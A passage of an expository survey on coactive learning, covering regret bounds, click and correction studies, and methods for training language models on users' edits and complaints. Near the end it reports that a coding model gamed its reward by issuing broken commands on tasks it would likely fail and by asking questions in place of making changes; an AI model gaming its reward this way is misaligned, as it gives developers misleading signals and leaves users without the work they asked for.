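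The perceptron's corresponding bound on total regret is 2√T/alpha. The new bound is lower only after about 108d² rounds, whatever the value of alpha. With ten features, that takes 10,800 rounds, or roughly three years at ten emails a day. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, it takes 1.8 billion rounds. Either method may do better in practice than its guarantee, but the proof that the new method's regret stops growing is no reason to stop using the perceptron with a large language model.

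The user's choices may differ from the learner's in fewer independent directions than the feature map has dimensions. Cai and colleagues give a version whose total regret is at most 84k, where k is the number of those directions. The learner doesn't need to know k in advance. If edits to a model with thousands of features vary in only 20 directions, this bound is lower than the perceptron's after about 700,000 rounds.

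### When the choice falls short

Real choices are often not the best available. Sakaue and colleagues handle this by running about log T copies of the online Newton step side by side, each with a different learning rate, and combining their predictions. Let Delta be the total utility by which the user's choices fall short of the best. Treating B, W and K as constants, total regret is then of order

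d ln T + √(Delta × d × ln T)

This regret compares the learner with the user's actual choices. If the user loses 0.05 of utility relative to the best option in every round, Delta is 0.05T, and the learner's average regret relative to her choices still tends to zero. The learner may, like her, keep losing 0.05 per round relative to the best options. Sakaue's simpler method achieves the same kind of bound without running several copies.

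Coactive feedback measures the shortfall as a fraction of the gap in utility between the draft and the best output. A user who always closes half of that gap ends up far from the best output when the draft is terrible and very close to it when the draft is nearly perfect. Her edited versions improve as the drafts do, so the learner can approach the best output even though she never writes it herself.

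A user whose choice is only guaranteed to be no worse than what she sees may give the learner far too little information. Gollapudi and colleagues study a user who receives a list of options and picks anything at least as good as the best of them. They construct a case, with two options on the list and a menu whose size is exponential in d, where any learner's regret against the best option grows in proportion to T until it is exponential in d. This is consistent with the 21d bound, which applies to regret against the user's choice. Converting that bound into one on regret against the best option requires a positive alpha.

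The method of Cai and colleagues has a different problem when users choose something worse than the learner's recommendation. Suppose these mistakes lower utility by C in total. If the learner is given an upper limit on C in advance, its total regret is of order d + C. Without that limit, regret can grow in proportion to T. The shrinking steps that otherwise keep regret from growing also limit the total distance the learner can move. An adversary can use up that distance with bad feedback, and the learner then can't recover even if all later feedback is honest. The perceptron needs no limit on mistakes because its steps never shrink, and its bound grows with the slack. For an assistant whose users sometimes make drafts worse, this may matter more than a faster rate.

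### Fewer edits without a perfect search

The proof by Cai and colleagues, like the perceptron's, doesn't require the learner to find the output that scores highest under its current weights. It only requires that the user's version have at least as much true utility as the learner's and score no higher under those weights.

The intermediate versions that Goetschalckx and colleagues record provide such a pair, and combining the two results gives a new limit on the expert's work. If each of the expert's operations adds at least kappa to utility, every corrected output adds at least kappa to the total improvement, which cannot exceed about 21d. The expert therefore corrects at most about 21d/kappa outputs, however long the system runs, whereas the perceptron's limit on corrected outputs grows with √T. With ten features and kappa = 0.1, the new limit is about 2,100 outputs.

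Fewer corrections don't guarantee excellent outputs, because the expert stops when no single operation helps enough. For example, a round trip can be far longer than the best one even if no exchange of two links would shorten it by much.

### Learning features from the user's reasons

All of these bounds assume that the feature map contains everything the user cares about. *Coactive Critiquing* (Teso, Dragone and Passerini, 2017) drops this assumption because people often discover their own criteria while looking at concrete options. For example, a traveller may swap Central Park for the Museum of Modern Art and only then realize that she prefers indoor activities in winter. The learner can ask why her version is better and turn her answer into a new feature, here one that is present when the trip is in winter and includes an indoor activity.

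Giving reasons takes effort, so the learner asks for them only when no set of weights on its current features would rank every edited version above its original. It checks this after each edit. Suppose the email assistant's only feature is length, and the user shortens a draft to her boss but lengthens one to a client. No weight on length fits both edits, so the assistant asks why, and she explains that her boss reads email on a phone. The assistant adds a feature for length in emails to the boss, with a starting weight of zero, and then makes the usual perceptron update.

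The regret bound is the perceptron's bound plus one new term, (sum of eta_t) / (alpha × T), where eta_t is the part of the user's improvement in round t that comes from features the learner doesn't yet have. Missing features therefore have the same effect as slack. A good reason removes the largest part of eta_t. Eta_t is negative when an edit makes things worse on the features the learner lacks.

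The test for when to ask assumes that contradictory edits come from missing features, but they can also come from mistakes. If the user once lengthens an email by accident, there may be no true feature that reconciles that edit with the others, and the learner could ask for a reason every time. Teso and colleagues did not see this in their experiments with simulated users. They also tried estimating whether noise or a missing feature was the more likely cause, but this brought no improvement. They leave the interface the difficult task of translating whatever the user says into a usable feature.

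A user's comment can also replace the edited output. In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) convert feedback such as "avoid doors" into a penalty on each action a robot could take. They prove that total regret is of order √T/alpha if the action with the lowest penalty closes at least a fraction alpha of the gap and some weights fit the penalties well. They tested the method in three houses with a simulated car that chose among 64 short paths. A programmed teacher corrected the car only when its loss exceeded a threshold. In one house, the loss fell close to zero within 5,000 steps for every kind of feedback. In the other two, it levelled off at around 20, which they attribute to the threshold being too high for the task.

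## Do people's clicks and corrections really point towards something better?

Most of the users studied so far have been simulated, and they improve the output because they are programmed to. Real people may click on the wrong thing or give up, and every shortfall in their feedback adds slack to the regret bound.

### Clicks on search results

To test the assumption on real behaviour, Shivaswamy and Joachims used records of 16 students who answered the same ten questions with Google. For five questions, the students had to find a particular page, such as the route map for Greyhound buses, and for the other five a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. The records came from an eye-tracking study by Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*.

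On average, a student tried 2.2 queries per question and clicked on 1.8 results. Shivaswamy and Joachims took the ranking from the student's first query as the system's output. They built the improved version by moving every result she clicked to the top, including results she found only after rephrasing her query. Five assessors had ranked all the results by relevance, which gave each result a score from 0 to 5. The utility of a ranking was the sum of its top ten scores, each divided by the logarithm of (position + 1), so higher positions counted more.

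For example, suppose Google returns pages A, B, C and D, in that order, with relevance scores of 1, 4, 2 and 5, and the student clicks on B and D. The rebuilt ranking is B, D, A, C. With base-2 logarithms, its utility is 8.5, compared with 6.7 for Google's ranking and 9.0 for the best order, D, B, C, A. The two clicks therefore give about 80% of the possible improvement.

In the real data, the rebuilt ranking was better than the original on about 60% of queries and worse on about 10%. Utility didn't change on the remaining 30%, nearly always because the student had clicked only on the top result or on nothing. A learner can easily detect those cases and skip them. When utility changed, it improved about six times in seven.

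Without the students' knowledge, the researchers swapped Google's top two results for about a third of them and reversed the whole page for another third. The rebuilt rankings were reliably better in these groups too, even though the clicks were worse. If 1 is the most relevant result on the page, the average click went to a result ranked 2.10 with the normal order and 2.45 with the reversed one. A reversed page is also much easier to improve, since almost anything a student picks will be better than the result at the top, which Google had ranked tenth, but coactive learning needs only that kind of relative improvement.

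Clicks are therefore more trustworthy as comparisons than as endorsements. If a student skips the second result and clicks on the third, we can infer that she thought the third looked better. In an earlier phase of the experiment, Joachims and colleagues found that such inferences matched the assessors' preferences 80.8% of the time. Two assessors agreed with each other 89.5% of the time, so there wasn't much room to do better. Treating each click as a sign that the page is relevant works less well, partly because students favoured the top link for its position.

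The study is small, and all the students were undergraduates at one university working on assigned questions. It also used the assessors' judgments of relevance as a proxy for what each student wanted. The study is decent evidence that clicks usually point towards better results, but it gives no estimate of alpha for other kinds of search.

### Learning from imperfect feedback

Sixteen students can't supply thousands of rounds of feedback, so Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated the learning. They used the Yahoo search data and a million ratings that 6,040 people had given to 3,900 films. They derived the films' features from half of these people's ratings and treated each of the other 3,020 people as a new user.

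When preferences fitted a weighted sum of the features, regret approached zero at every alpha tested. This held even when some replies were random, as long as the average reply still closed enough of the gap.

Regret stayed higher when the feedback came from human relevance labels or from ratings rounded to whole stars. More effort from the user doesn't guarantee better feedback. A simulated searcher who examined 25 results before choosing the best five gave slightly worse feedback than one who examined ten. The labels contain errors, and a searcher who chooses the highest-labelled results from a longer list will choose more whose labels are too high.

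The preference perceptron coped well with this noise. It beat the support vector machine on both datasets, whereas without noise its lead was clear only on films. In web search, a dueling-bandit learner took about 28,000 rounds to match what the perceptron achieved in fewer than 100, with or without noise. The dueling learner was this slow even though Shivaswamy and Joachims had chosen its settings with hindsight. However, it tests random changes to its weights, which makes it a weak baseline. A learner that chose its comparisons carefully should do better.

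### Correcting a robot's arm

Coactive learning has also worked on physical robots with real users. *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) used the preference perceptron to teach two robots how to move objects. One robot had 35 household tasks, such as carrying water near a laptop, and the other had 16 tasks at a grocery checkout, such as moving a knife with a person nearby. The features recorded how the arm bent, how the object tilted and how close it came to, for example, fragile or electronic items.

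Users watched the robot's proposed motions in a simulator. They could click on the first one that was better than the top-ranked motion, or correct one point on the path by pushing the real arm into place. On the household robot, they dragged the point on a screen instead.

To compare methods, Jain and colleagues had experts rate 3,400 motions from 1 to 5. The table gives the rating of the motion each method ranked first, as a fraction of the best rating available. The figures are averages over 20 rounds of feedback, with no earlier training.

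| Method | Checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Path that only avoids collisions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-written rules | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats every correction as the best motion | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The last two methods both learned from users' corrections but interpreted them differently. If a method treats each correction as the ideal, a user who improves a motion step by step soon contradicts her earlier corrections. At the checkout, the learner that treated corrections this way did worse than rules written by hand.

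Seven people then trained the robots on ten tasks each, stopping when they were satisfied. They needed about three clicks and two path corrections per task, which took 5.5 minutes at the checkout. After about five pieces of feedback, they rated the result higher than that of a system trained in advance on the experts' ratings. Two users gave the pre-trained system particularly low marks, perhaps because their tastes differed from the experts'.

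There were few users, and they judged their own work. The experiment is good evidence that non-experts can supply coactive feedback, but because these users were correcting the robot on purpose, it doesn't show that a system can pick up such feedback from what people do anyway.

### Complaints to chatbots

People who use chatbots give feedback unprompted. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and points out that she wanted only one word. A complaint, unlike a click or a corrected path, usually doesn't contain a better output, so a model has to write one.

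Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two collections of real conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS comes from a site where people compare chatbots. The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Later in a conversation, more than half of the messages contained feedback. Most of it was negative, with users rephrasing the request, pointing out an error or asking for something that was missing. Refusals made up less than 3% of the chatbots' responses, so they can't explain most of the complaints.

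Praise was rare and sometimes undesirable as a training signal. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users often praised a model for complying with an inappropriate request. Such praise may be sincere, but coactive learning assumes that the system and the user share a goal, and in these cases the developer doesn't want the system to share the user's goal.

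Liu and colleagues therefore concentrated on complaints. They took 20,000 conversations in which a user had complained and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of those in the logs, to answer each original request twice, once with the complaint included and once without it. They then trained two smaller models on each set of answers and scored them on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which has real requests about five times as long.

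| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, complaint hidden | MT-Bench, complaint shown | WildBench, complaint hidden | WildBench, complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the content of the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions but hurt in all four on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the long questions already spell out what the user wants. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely.

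That seems plausible given how the training works. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The vegan recipe is better for her, but nothing in her first message called for it. A model trained to give that recipe in reply to the first message learns to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. In coactive terms, her correction changed the context, but the training data paired the improved output with the old context.

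The automatic labels were also poor. GPT-4o-mini picked out the complaints, but its labels of positive, negative or neither matched the researchers' own for only 55% of the messages they checked, so some of the "complaints" in the training data were probably not complaints.

### Is the feedback at fault, or the judge?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute that such feedback is too noisy to be useful. They planted errors in good answers to 500 hard prompts and asked models to improve the altered answers with and without a comment explaining the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% without it and 78% with it. Telling a model only that something was wrong also helped, but less.

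With real complaints, the share of issues resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are weaker evidence because a model given a complaint will naturally address it more often, and because human checks agreed only loosely with the automatic verdicts on real conversations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at real cases in which only the answer written with feedback had resolved the issue. Surprisingly, a stronger model acting as judge preferred that answer 34% of the time when Gemini had written both versions and 54% when Qwen had. Judges tended to miss the errors that models couldn't fix without help, and style influenced their choices.

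Judging errors may well have hidden some of the value of feedback in earlier studies, but they don't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results. GPT-4 judged both of their benchmarks, and on the short questions it usually favoured the models trained with complaints. It might have missed more on the harder tasks, but the vegan pasta problem would remain even with a perfect judge. By Don-Yehiya and colleagues' count, only 47.9% of the complaints they extracted should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

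### Sorting the feedback first

If about half of all complaints are personal or specific to one occasion, a learner should sort them before it learns from them. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits each message into separate points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. Correcting a factual error is a fix, because any good answer would need it. Asking for an analogy from the kitchen is an optional refinement. Asking for an unrelated poem is of no use, because it teaches the learner nothing about the first answer. In real conversations, about 19% of the points were fixes, 43% were refinements and 38% were of no use.

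Only the fixes change how the model answers by default. The model learns to predict the words it would have favoured had it seen the fix in advance, a method adapted from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. A second component, which learns from the refinements, reads each draft and decides whether to leave it alone or suggest a change.

After training on real feedback, a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 65.9% to 69.7%. The score was 67.6% when fixes and refinements went through the same training. It was 57.6%, well below the starting score, when the second component was trained without examples of drafts it should leave alone. This looks like the failure that Liu and colleagues suspected on WildBench, where a model adds things nobody asked for. On new requests from real users, the full method's gain was only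 about one percentage point, as scored by a reward model.

Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with the simulated feedback used in many experiments. A language model judged whether the first piece of feedback on each task was relevant, specific, informative about the problem and possible to act on. Simulated feedback met all four criteria in 97.0% of tasks, and real feedback in 50.4%. Matching the types of task barely narrowed the difference. Experiments with simulated users, including many in coactive learning, probably overstate how fast a system would learn from the public.

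### When implicit feedback is reliable

Implicit feedback is most reliable when the user has looked at the options being compared and can tell which is better. A searcher can open two pages and see which one answers her question, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may thank it for a wrong answer. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), about a small language model that learns from its users, therefore recommends trusting a user's verdict only if the user can check the result. It also recommends ignoring unclear reactions and adding verified outcomes where they exist. Actions may be more reliable evidence than remarks, since a customer who politely gives up still buys nothing. But some actions, such as returning a purchase, can take weeks to show up.

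The improvement also has to follow from something the system could have known. If the user's instruction says "Thursday" but the email assistant writes "Tuesday", the assistant should learn from her correction. If she also adds that Dana should bring the slides, which she had never mentioned, that improves the email too, but the assistant might wrongly learn to ask everyone for slides.

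## How are language models trained on users' edits?

When a user edits a language model's draft, the developer has two versions of the same text and some reason to believe the second is better. The preference perceptron can learn from such a pair, but it only adjusts weights on a fixed feature map. Developers usually retrain the network itself, which also changes the features, and the proof of the perceptron's regret bound doesn't cover that. Tucker and colleagues extended the bound to any method that learns from pairwise preferences and used the result to design an algorithm for language models.

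### From ranking errors to regret

Take any method that turns the pairs collected so far into a scoring function, h_t. In round t, the learner presents the draft y_t that h_t scores highest, and the user returns ȳ_t. If h_t scores the draft at least as high as the edited version, the method's loss on the pair is U(x_t, ȳ_t) − U(x_t, y_t). Otherwise, the loss is the same difference with its sign reversed. The loss is therefore positive when the method ranks the pair wrongly and negative when it ranks the pair correctly, and confusing two nearly equal emails costs almost nothing. With L_T as the total loss over T rounds, the theorem is

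average regret ≤ (sum of slacks) / (alpha × T) + L_T / (alpha × T)

The proof is short:

1. By the definition of slack, the regret in each round is at most the user's improvement plus the slack, divided by alpha.
2. The learner showed the draft with the highest score, so h_t cannot score the edited version higher. The loss on the pair is therefore exactly the user's improvement.
3. Adding up the rounds and dividing by T gives the bound.

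The perceptron's bound follows at once, because L_T is then the user's total improvement, which the perceptron's proof limits to 2R‖w*‖√T.

Tucker and colleagues don't expect a comparable formula for large neural networks, so the theorem gives no learning rate for language models. It does limit regret when the learner's errors are always small. For example, if the learner's score differences between draft and edit are always within 0.1 of the true differences in utility, a wrongly ranked pair can differ in utility by at most 0.1, and average regret is at most 0.2 when alpha = 0.5 and there is no slack. But 95% accuracy on randomly chosen pairs would guarantee little, because the learner shows the drafts it scores highest, and it often overrates those.

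### The CoRLL algorithm

Tucker and colleagues call their algorithm CoRLL. It combines coactive feedback with DPO:

1. Sample k drafts from the current model.
2. Score each draft by the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model, and show the user the draft with the highest score.
3. Record the user's edited version as preferred to the draft.
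4. After collecting a batch of pairs, typically 64, take one DPO training step and continue with the updated model.

The score in step 2 measures how much training has raised a draft's probability, so a draft can be very likely and still score poorly. At k = 1, the algorithm shows the model's only draft, whatever its score. This can still work because training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. In a test with a small model that wrote film reviews, sampling three drafts worked clearly better than sampling one, but sampling nine worked little better than sampling three. The larger experiments sampled one draft to reduce computation.

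### Learning from a simulated expert

Asking people to edit tens of thousands of drafts would have cost too much, so Tucker and colleagues simulated the user. They trained an "expert" language model on existing human preferences and treated its direct preference optimization (DPO) score for a response as the response's true value to the user. They trained two Llama 2 models from 2023 on the simulated user's edits, one with 7 billion parameters that summarized Reddit posts and one with 13 billion that acted as a helpful assistant.

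The expert either rewrote only the end of a draft or wrote five new responses and returned the worst one that still beat the draft. When it rewrote the end, it replaced the last 5 or 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) in summaries of up to 50 tokens, and the last 10 or 20 in assistant replies of up to 100. The learner's utility rose in every case, even when the expert changed just five tokens.

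Tucker and colleagues also trained models on dueling feedback, in which the expert chose between two random outputs from the current model. They then had GPT-4 compare each trained model with its starting model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model.

| Feedback | Summaries | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Coactive | 67.4% | 58.8% |
| Coactive with errors | 67.3% | 58.9% |
| Dueling, without errors | 56.0% | 54.4% |

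The coactive rows come from runs in which the expert wrote new responses, so they don't measure learning from small edits. GPT-4 judged outputs for only 100 prompts, so the gap on the assistant task is too small to rely on. The gap on summaries is more convincing, although a dueling learner with carefully chosen pairs might have narrowed it.

In the runs with errors, the expert sometimes returned a response that was worse than the draft. This became more common as the drafts improved, and by the end more than 35% of the preferences on summaries and more than 45% on the assistant task were wrong. Learning still worked in these runs, as it did in the film review test with about 40% wrong preferences. These results are weaker evidence of robustness than the percentages suggest, because the mistakes were mild and added little slack. When none of the expert's responses beat the draft, the simulator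 returned the best of them, and the wrong responses added to the film review test were chosen to be as close to the draft's utility as possible. A single wrong preference does far more damage if, for example, a person accidentally deletes the meeting time from an email.

The experiments also didn't test several ways in which real users may differ from the simulated expert. The expert's utility had exactly the mathematical form that DPO fits, but a person's preferences may not. The expert also wasn't subject to fatigue or changes of mind. The learning curve for summaries runs to about 80,000 comparisons, which someone who edits ten emails a day would need 22 years to supply. The experiments therefore support learning from many users' pooled edits better than they support Tucker and colleagues' hope of personalizing a model for each user.

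### Writing the preference down

An assistant for one person needs to learn from far fewer edits. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) leave the language model unchanged and have it keep written notes about the user, such as "bullet points, brief". The user can read and correct the notes, and the developer doesn't have to train and safety-test a separate model for each user.

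For each new document, the CIPHER algorithm finds the most similar past documents and uses the language model to merge the notes attached to them. It adds the merged note to the prompt and generates a draft. If the user changes very little, CIPHER keeps the note. If she changes more, it uses the language model to infer a preference that would explain her edits and stores that preference for future documents.

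Gao and colleagues measure success by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the draft into the edited version. Edit distance doesn't always track utility. Correcting "Tuesday" to "Thursday" changes about one token and may prevent a missed meeting, while deleting a harmless 30-word paragraph removes at least 30 tokens.

"Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits" introduced the two tasks that later studies adopted: summarizing documents and writing emails from notes. GPT-4 simulated a user whose hidden preferences depended on the source of the document, which the assistant was not told. For example, the simulated user preferred bullet points for Wikipedia pages and a playful story for news articles.

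Over 200 documents, the best version of CIPHER cut total edit distance by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails. This was about 37% of the reduction achieved by an assistant given the true preferences on summaries, and 78% on emails. On summaries, keeping a single note for all documents was worse than learning nothing, because a style that suits one source can be badly wrong for another.

Three people also edited a small set of summaries. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of those written with the true preferences. But Gao and colleagues told them which preferences to enforce, so even these edits weren't based on the editors' own taste.

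### One edit, three training signals

A company with thousands of logged edits can afford to retrain its model. Misra and colleagues point out that each logged edit supports three kinds of training at once:

- As a target text, the edited version is an example to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model writes ȳ in response to x.
- As a preference, the edit shows that ȳ is better than y, and DPO can train on the pair.
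- As a cost, the edit distance shows how much work the draft caused. The developer fits a model that predicts this cost for any draft, then uses reinforcement learning to favour drafts with a low predicted cost.

In all three cases, the goal is a model that minimizes the expected edit cost c(x, y) plus a penalty, weighted by beta, for moving away from the starting model π_0. The ideal model π*(y|x) is proportional to π_0(y|x) × exp(−c(x, y)/beta), so a draft becomes less likely the more editing it would need.

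To analyse the first two methods, Misra and colleagues need an assumption about how people edit. Write q(ȳ|x, y) for the chance that the user turns draft y into ȳ. Their balance equation is

q(ȳ|x, y) / q(y|x, ȳ) = π*(ȳ|x) / π*(y|x)

If the ideal model is four times as likely to write the friendly version of an email as the stiff one, a user given the stiff version is four times as likely to change it to the friendly one as a user given the friendly version is to change it to the stiff one. A user who kept re-editing her own text would eventually produce each version as often as the ideal model does.

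The equation leads directly to the Bradley-Terry model. A pair of texts can enter the logs in two ways: the model wrote y and the user changed it to ȳ, or the model wrote ȳ and the user changed it to y. The odds of the first against the second are

[π_0(y|x) × q(ȳ|x, y)] / [π_0(ȳ|x) × q(y|x, ȳ)] = exp([c(x, y) − c(x, ȳ)] / beta)

The balance equation lets us replace the ratio of the q's with a ratio of ideal probabilities. The starting model's probabilities then cancel, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula with −c/beta as the utility. If the stiff draft needs 12 tokens of editing on average, the friendly one needs 8, and beta is 4, the friendly draft will be the user's edited version in 73% of the logged pairs. DPO is therefore a valid method for edits even though a person wrote one text in each pair.

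The assumption is quite strong. A user who always changes "Dear" to "Hi" and never the reverse violates it, because the left side is then infinite, while a language model gives both greetings some probability. Misra and colleagues construct an example to show that the assumption can hold, but in it, what the user writes doesn't depend on the draft at all, whereas real edits depend heavily on the draft.

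### What limits each method

The guarantee for supervised fine-tuning also depends on gamma, the smallest chance that the user turns a draft into the best possible output, and on D, the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. D is 0 if the two models are equally likely to write any given text and 1 if they have no possible outputs in common.

| Use of the edit | Error that more data can't remove | What raises the number of edits needed |
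|---|---|---|
| Target text | Up to order (1 − gamma) × D | A larger set of candidate models |
| Preference | None | Logged pairs that reveal little about the models DPO might choose |
| Cost | None | A complicated cost function, or ideal drafts that the starting model rarely writes |

For all three methods, halving the target error quadruples the number of edits needed. Fine-tuning also has an error that more edits can't remove, because it copies the edited text, including any faults. With D = 0.5, this error is of order 0.1 if gamma is 0.8 and 0.475 if gamma is 0.05. Gamma is probably tiny for a free-form email, since hardly anyone would produce the single best wording. DPO avoids this problem by learning only the direction of the change, so a half-finished edit still helps.

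Repeating the process can also remove the error. If the company deploys the fine-tuned model, collects edits to its drafts and fine-tunes again, each cycle multiplies the distance to the ideal model by 1 − gamma, apart from sampling error. At gamma = 0.1, reducing the distance by 90% takes 22 cycles, and each cycle requires about 23% more edits than the last. Misra and colleagues prove that total regret then grows roughly like √T, the same rate as the perceptron's.

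The bound for the cost method holds without the balance equation, but it requires a pessimistic estimate, which gives each draft the highest cost that any plausible cost function would assign to it. This keeps the model from favouring unfamiliar drafts that only appear to have a low cost. Computing the estimate is impractical for a language model, and Misra and colleagues didn't test the method.

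### Full edits and partial edits

They did test the other two on the tasks of Gao and colleagues, with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 as the user. A "strong" user enforced every preference that applied to a document, while a "weak" user enforced a random subset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails edited by either the strong or the weak user, then tested it with the strong user on 200 new documents. The combined method below trains one model on a weighted sum of the DPO and fine-tuning objectives. The figures are average edit distances, as a fraction of the draft's length.

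| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combined | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Bandit | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The results for partial edits match the theory. Fine-tuning on the weak user's summaries brought almost no improvement, and on both tasks DPO did better than fine-tuning. With complete edits, neither method was consistently better.

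DPO made summaries worse than no training when the edits were complete, which the theory didn't predict. This may be partly because models trained with DPO, alone or in the combined method, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Misra and colleagues cut off the repetitions before measuring the edits. The combined method was by far the best on summaries, but on emails with partial edits it was hardly better than no training. The researchers suspect that they weighted the two objectives wrongly, because the edits they used to choose the weighting may not have predicted performance with the test user.

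### Choosing a model after release

A company can't know in advance which method will suit its users. Misra and colleagues therefore deploy all three trained models and let a bandit algorithm choose which one writes each draft. The algorithm tries each model once. After that, it picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − b × √(ln t / number of times used)

where t is the current round and b controls how much it explores. The second term favours models with a short record, which may be better than they have looked so far. For instance, say that after 80 drafts the DPO model has an average cost of 0.40 over 64 uses and the fine-tuned model 0.50 over 16. At b = 0.5, their values are about 0.27 and 0.24, so the fine-tuned model gets another try. If it keeps doing badly, its value rises and the algorithm uses it less.

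Exploration reduces performance somewhat, and the bandit did worse than the combined method in three of the four settings. It did better on emails with partial edits, where the combined method failed. Misra and colleagues emphasize the worst case, which they measure as a method's largest gap from the best method in any setting. That gap was 0.159 for the bandit and 0.161 for the combined method, a negligible difference. When they tested the models with a different simulated user, Llama 3.3, the gaps were 0.086 and 0.096, respectively. The bandit seems like a reasonable choice for a company that can't tell which setting it is in, but these results don't show that it beats a well-tuned combined method.

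### When real people do the editing

In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) ran a simplified version of Gao and colleagues' set-up, with both GPT-4o and real people as users. The system, also GPT-4o, wrote summaries for a given audience, such as children watching television. It learned either by seeing each user's last five edits or by keeping a running list of their preferences.

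With simulated users, both methods reduced editing after a single example and then stopped improving. With 30 real people, showing the system past edits brought no significant improvement. The running list brought a significant improvement, but only eight people tested it, and all of them seemed to be just cutting sentences. Gröner and Chiou suspect they were tired, and conclude that neither method was worth the computation it required.

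The people edited quite differently from GPT-4o. Their summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for GPT-4o's. GPT-4o rewrote readily and in a consistent, exaggerated style, which made its preferences easy to infer. When people deleted sentences, the system recorded that they had shortened the text "significantly" but didn't record a target length, and its later summaries were no shorter.

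The sample was small, and the participants were writing for an assigned audience. People editing their own emails may take more care. Of the 46 participants who spent a plausible amount of time on the task, Gröner and Chiou excluded 16 because they hadn't changed the first summary. A deployed assistant can't exclude such users, so a system that counts edits gives a poor draft a perfect score when someone leaves it unchanged.

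People may edit very little even when the text is supposed to express their own views. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked writers to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Edits were so much rarer and smaller than expected that the researchers gave up measuring their size and recorded only whether a writer had made any. Some paragraphs may have needed no changes, but edit data alone can't distinguish them from paragraphs that writers merely tolerated.

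Professional writers who set out to improve a text give much better feedback. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) describes reward models trained on experts' edits, with each edited version treated as preferred to the original. These models scored highest on a benchmark built from five sets of writing preferences, on which leading language models did little better than chance. Their scores for new texts also agreed with other professionals' judgments. This is good evidence that edits can carry information about quality, though these experts were editing as a task rather than in the course of their own work.

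*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor trains its coding model on rewards derived from users' responses as they work. Cursor releases an updated model as often as every five hours. In a controlled comparison, the share of the model's code changes that stayed in users' projects rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The approach resembles the cost method that Misra and colleagues analysed but didn't run, although Cursor rewards several kinds of behaviour and doesn't treat edits as preference pairs.

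Cursor's model also learned to exploit the rewards. At first, the company discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky changes, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer code changes and adjusted the reward. An email assistant trained only to reduce edit distance could similarly learn to ask questions instead of writing drafts, unless its developers also count the time users spend answering.

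## How does an active learner decide which example to ask about?

An active learner picks an example and asks a person to label it, whereas a system that learns from edits and clicks has to take whatever feedback arrives. Suppose the email assistant gives each draft a formality score from 0 to 1, and the user finds a draft acceptable for clients if its score is at or above some threshold. To find the threshold, the assistant can show her one draft at a time and ask whether it is acceptable.

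Binary search solves this problem quickly. The assistant first asks about a draft with a score of 0.5. If the user accepts it, the threshold is at most 0.5, and the next question is about a draft at 0.25. If she rejects it, the next question is about a draft at 0.75. After 10 answers, the threshold lies in an interval of width 1/1,024, or about 0.001. If scores are spread evenly and the assistant asks about random drafts, it needs on the order of 1,000 labels for the same precision. The advantage grows with the precision required. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives the example of a problem that takes a million random labels or about 20 chosen ones.

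Here the candidate rules are all the possible thresholds, and the version space is the set of thresholds that fit every answer so far. Binary search works because each question eliminates half of the version space, whichever answer the user gives. Random drafts become less useful as the interval of remaining thresholds shrinks. Once it is 0.01 wide, 99 out of 100 random drafts fall outside it, and the assistant could have predicted the user's answers to those.

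### Where the examples come from

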